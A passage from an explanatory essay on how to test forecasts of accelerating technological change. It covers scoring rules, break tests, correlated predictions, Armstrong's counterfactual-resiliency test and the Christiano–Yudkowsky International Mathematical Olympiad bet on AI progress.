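|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8-fold | 16% | 4% | −2.64 | −4.64 |
| 8-fold to 32-fold | 34% | 18% | −1.56 | −2.47 |
| 32-fold to 128-fold | 34% | 37% | −1.56 | −1.43 |
| Over 128-fold | 16% | 41% | −2.64 | −1.29 |

If performance grows 200-fold, the accelerating forecast scores 1.36 bits higher, because it assigned 2.56 times as much probability to the range containing that result. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then assign a 72% probability to the accelerating one. If performance grows 64-fold, the accelerating forecast scores only 0.12 bits higher.

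Even if the forecaster who predicts acceleration is right about everything, the expected gain is only 0.36 bits per technology. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, so testing for acceleration of this size requires about a dozen independent technologies, each observed for ten years.

### Percentiles and changes of rate

Scores show which forecast did better, but not what was wrong with the other one. To find that out, one can check the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. In the example, 64-fold growth falls at the 69th percentile of the constant-rate forecast and the 39th percentile of the accelerating one. Over many calibrated forecasts, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, as they should have been in Roodman's test on the history of world output.

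*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes the shapes that departures from evenness take. If outcomes pile up at both ends, the forecasts were too narrow, and if they bunch in the middle, the forecasts were too wide. A slope towards one side indicates bias. This is the pattern to look for here, because constant-rate forecasts will be too low if change is accelerating. If the accelerating forecast above were right, about 79% of outcomes would exceed the constant-rate median. With 20 independent technologies, the chance of 15 or more exceeding it would then be about 75%, compared with 2% under a constant rate.

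An even spread is not enough to make a forecast useful. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, distinguishes calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the probabilities are. Someone who always forecasts the historical spread of growth rates across all technologies could pass the percentile check while knowing nothing about any one technology.

A more direct test is whether the average growth rate changed at some date. If the date is fixed in advance, the test simply compares the average before it with the average after it. With 30 yearly changes, a volatility of 0.15 and a break in the middle, the difference has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the two averages would have to differ by about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

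The test can mislead because people usually choose the date by looking at the graph. Any noisy series has some date after which growth looks faster or slower than before. If an analyst tries every break that leaves at least five changes on each side and keeps the best, a series with no break will pass that 5% test about a quarter of the time. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews derived stricter thresholds for such searches. They require a difference of nearly three standard errors (about 16 points in this example) instead of two.

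One way to avoid the problem is to take the date from other data, as Kott, Perconti and Leslie did when they tested infantry weapons for a break at Lienhard's date of 1832. Another is to wait for new data. Anyone who noticed in 2025 that AI progress had sped up in 2024 can test the idea using only models released after 2025. Passing this test would not show whether the rate rose once or keeps rising. To test whether it keeps rising, the forecaster has to predict a further rise and its size.

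### Thirty predictions that amount to three

All these checks assume that the forecasts are independent. Suppose a forecaster makes 30 predictions about dictation, translating telephones, talking computers and other products that all need good speech recognition, which has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If it does, each prediction has an 80% chance of coming true, and otherwise they all fail. The right probability for each prediction is therefore 40%.

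Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 30 predictions a 40% chance of coming true, but the predictions are linked, so either about 24 come true or none do. The forecaster will still look badly calibrated, because a hit rate near 40% is almost impossible. If about 24 come true, the forecaster will look far too cautious, and if none do, far too optimistic.

When every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. So n predictions carry as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent ones:

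effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 30 predictions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 30/9.7, or about 3.

| Correlation between outcomes | Effective number of predictions out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.67 (the speech example) | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

Suppose a forecaster's true success rate is 50%. With 30 independent predictions, the observed rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the predictions have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the standard error rises to 28 points, so an observed rate of 25% or 75% would not be surprising. Making more predictions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of independent predictions cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

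Nobody can measure the correlation from a single list, because the shared event happens only once. But the forecaster can reduce the problem by giving speech recognition its own probability and making the other predictions conditional on it. If speech recognition arrives late, the conditional predictions are void, and only one forecast has failed. Including technologies with little in common also helps.

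### Would the trend have survived a different history?

Data on long-run growth can't be multiplied in this way, because there is only one human history. Armstrong's *Non-causal models* (2012) proposes a check that needs no new data. To test a model that extends a past trend without explaining it, the forecaster imagines plausible changes to history. The model is suspect if these changes would alter the trend, and so the model's prediction, without much affecting the real outcome, or if they would alter the outcome but not the trend. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual resiliency* classes this as a plausibility test, which is fair, since it yields no probability.

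Robin Hanson's growth-mode model does badly. It predicts the next speed-up from the dates and growth rates of earlier ones, and Hanson thought the only plausible cause of that speed-up was copyable minds, meaning AI or computer emulations of human brains. Armstrong points out that a different climate could have delayed farming by a very long time, and that better crops or more animals suited to domestication could have brought it sooner. It is hard to see why the number of such animals in prehistory should affect how long after the industrial revolution people learn to copy a brain. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been much easier to preserve and slice for scanning, and emulations might have arrived in the 1960s without any change in earlier growth rates.

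Armstrong and his co-authors applied the same test to Kurzweil's law when they objected that an asteroid could have delayed the evolution of life. Because the law covers the whole history of life, Armstrong could even imagine the Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, killing off all humans.

Armstrong struggled to think of an event that would have broken Moore's law. Neither an early bankruptcy at Intel nor a failure to think of some important use for computers would clearly have done so. His best suggestion in the discussion was a worldwide communist takeover, because there was some evidence that the computer industries of communist states had not kept to Moore's law.

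Some commenters thought Armstrong's test was too easy on Moore's law. One said that an asteroid in 1985 would have ended it too. Armstrong replied that he had used only the kinds of event that each model already covers. Kurzweil's trend is supposed to have held through many mass extinctions, so one more should not break it, but Moore's law includes no such claim. Another commenter thought the test merely counted cases, about 25 doublings for Moore's law against four for Hanson's model. That explains part of the result, since a pattern that has held under many conditions is less likely to break under a new one.

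A more serious objection is that people can imagine things that could never have happened. Armstrong supposed that ancient Greece, with its steam engines and mathematicians, might have industrialised. Readers answered that industry also needed cheap coal, better metalworking and a commercial society, and that a primitive steam engine could not compete with an animal walking in a circle. One reader noted that after a couple of million years of hunting and gathering, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. Armstrong conceded that if some unknown process caused farming to arise at that time, Hanson's dates are less accidental than they look. Another reader suggested that the common cause was the end of the last ice age. That would support Armstrong, because the date of farming would then depend on the climate, which has no bearing on computers.

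Armstrong defends the test on the grounds that it moves the argument forward. A defender of the model must abandon it, show that the imagined history contradicts it, or explain why the change would not have had the supposed effect. Any of these is more useful than trading impressions about whether a trend is believable.

His verdict on Moore's law is the weakest of the three. He admits that nobody really knew what caused the trend, and that alone would make it hard to imagine what could have broken it. Bloom and his co-authors later identified part of the cause as a rise in research effort, which a much smaller chip market could not have paid for. One reader pointed out that the chip industry used Moore's law as a plan, so some of its regularity came from companies working to a timetable, though another asked why they didn't then plan a doubling every month. Moore's law is still sturdier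 than the other two trends, but it depends on spending, and it could reach a physical limit even if it would have survived a different past.

### The bets between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement about acceleration into bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their positions. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy more gradually than Yudkowsky did. He expected world output, which now doubles in about 25 years, to double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected no such warning. He thought progress might look smooth afterwards to someone who had found the right measure, but the results people care about could still arrive all at once, as the first nuclear bomb did.

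World output was the obvious thing to bet on, but such a bet was nearly impossible to settle. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano offered terms under which Yudkowsky would win once the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that if Yudkowsky was right about what followed, the bet would pay out only right before the end. For earlier years, both men expected trends to continue and would have looked up the same graphs. Yudkowsky also listed outcomes he thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, but Christiano didn't expect that either.

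They did find one clear difference. Christiano gave an 8% chance to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% and calculated how their logarithmic scores would differ. Yudkowsky would score log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, more than Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano would score log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, more than Yudkowsky if none did.

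By his own probability, then, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.05 bits from the bet. If one of them had said 25% and the other 75%, the expected gain would have been 0.79 bits, sixteen times as much. We usually learn very little from a bet between two people who both think an event is unlikely, although we can learn more if it happens.

It happened in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of the six problems. A commenter reports that Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky scored one bit more than Christiano, which would move someone who had trusted the two men equally to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had at first endorsed that adjustment but then agreed with a reader that it was too large, since neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours. Both did worse than a coin-flipper, who would have scored −1 bit; Yudkowsky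 scored −2.6 and Christiano −3.6.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of these contests, and none did. In 2024 a Google system solved the sixth problem, but under a rule Christiano had set in advance, the hardest problem that year was the third, which the system did not solve. In 2025 both models failed on the sixth problem, which only six of 630 human contestants solved completely, as Simon Willison notes. Christiano earned no credit against Yudkowsky for this forecast, because Yudkowsky had stated no probability.

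The wording of the gold-medal forecast caused more trouble. Traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems, until Christiano ruled that the system had to exist before the contest. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, so a gold-level model built that autumn would have met his wording but not Christiano's rule.

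The result was poor evidence about whether change is sudden or gradual. Christiano had written beforehand that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it was a weak test of extending trends because there was almost no trend to extend. He did say that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden take-off from 30% to 50%. But AI had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, which looks fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system.

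A better bet would use many measures and define what counts as a jump. One participant in the 2021 discussion suggested betting on how many of a group of AI benchmarks would break above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle what counts as a break. Suppose they had chosen 20 independent measures and defined a jump as ten years' progress at the old rate within one year. If each measure had a 5% chance of a jump under the gradual view and a 20% chance under the sudden view, and the sudden view were correct, its expected gain would be about 4 bits, eighty times that of the Olympiad bet. Shared causes among the measures would reduce this gain. Each man would also have to agree that his probabilities followed from his theory, since otherwise the loser could keep his theory and say that only the probabilities were wrong.

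### Events that happen only once

None of this can calibrate a forecast of the Singularity, since a one-off event has no frequency, but the logarithmic score can still compare forecasts. If one person gives 60% to a Singularity by 2045 and another gives 10%, the first will score 2.6 bits better if it happens, and the second 1.2 bits better if it doesn't. But a single result can't show whether 60% was too high, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten.

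The usual remedy is to treat the event as one of a group of similar events and use the group's frequency, but people disagree about which group to use. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis". One side says AI will change the world slowly because it resembles the industrial revolution, and the other says it will do so quickly because it resembles the step from chimpanzees to humans. More data on either case won't establish which one AI resembles.

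A forecaster's record on other questions helps somewhat, because someone whose 70% forecasts come true half the time is probably overconfident elsewhere too. But the record is informative only to the extent that the questions are similar. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both have spent twenty years making perfectly calibrated forecasts from ordinary trends and still have disagreed about when those trends would break.
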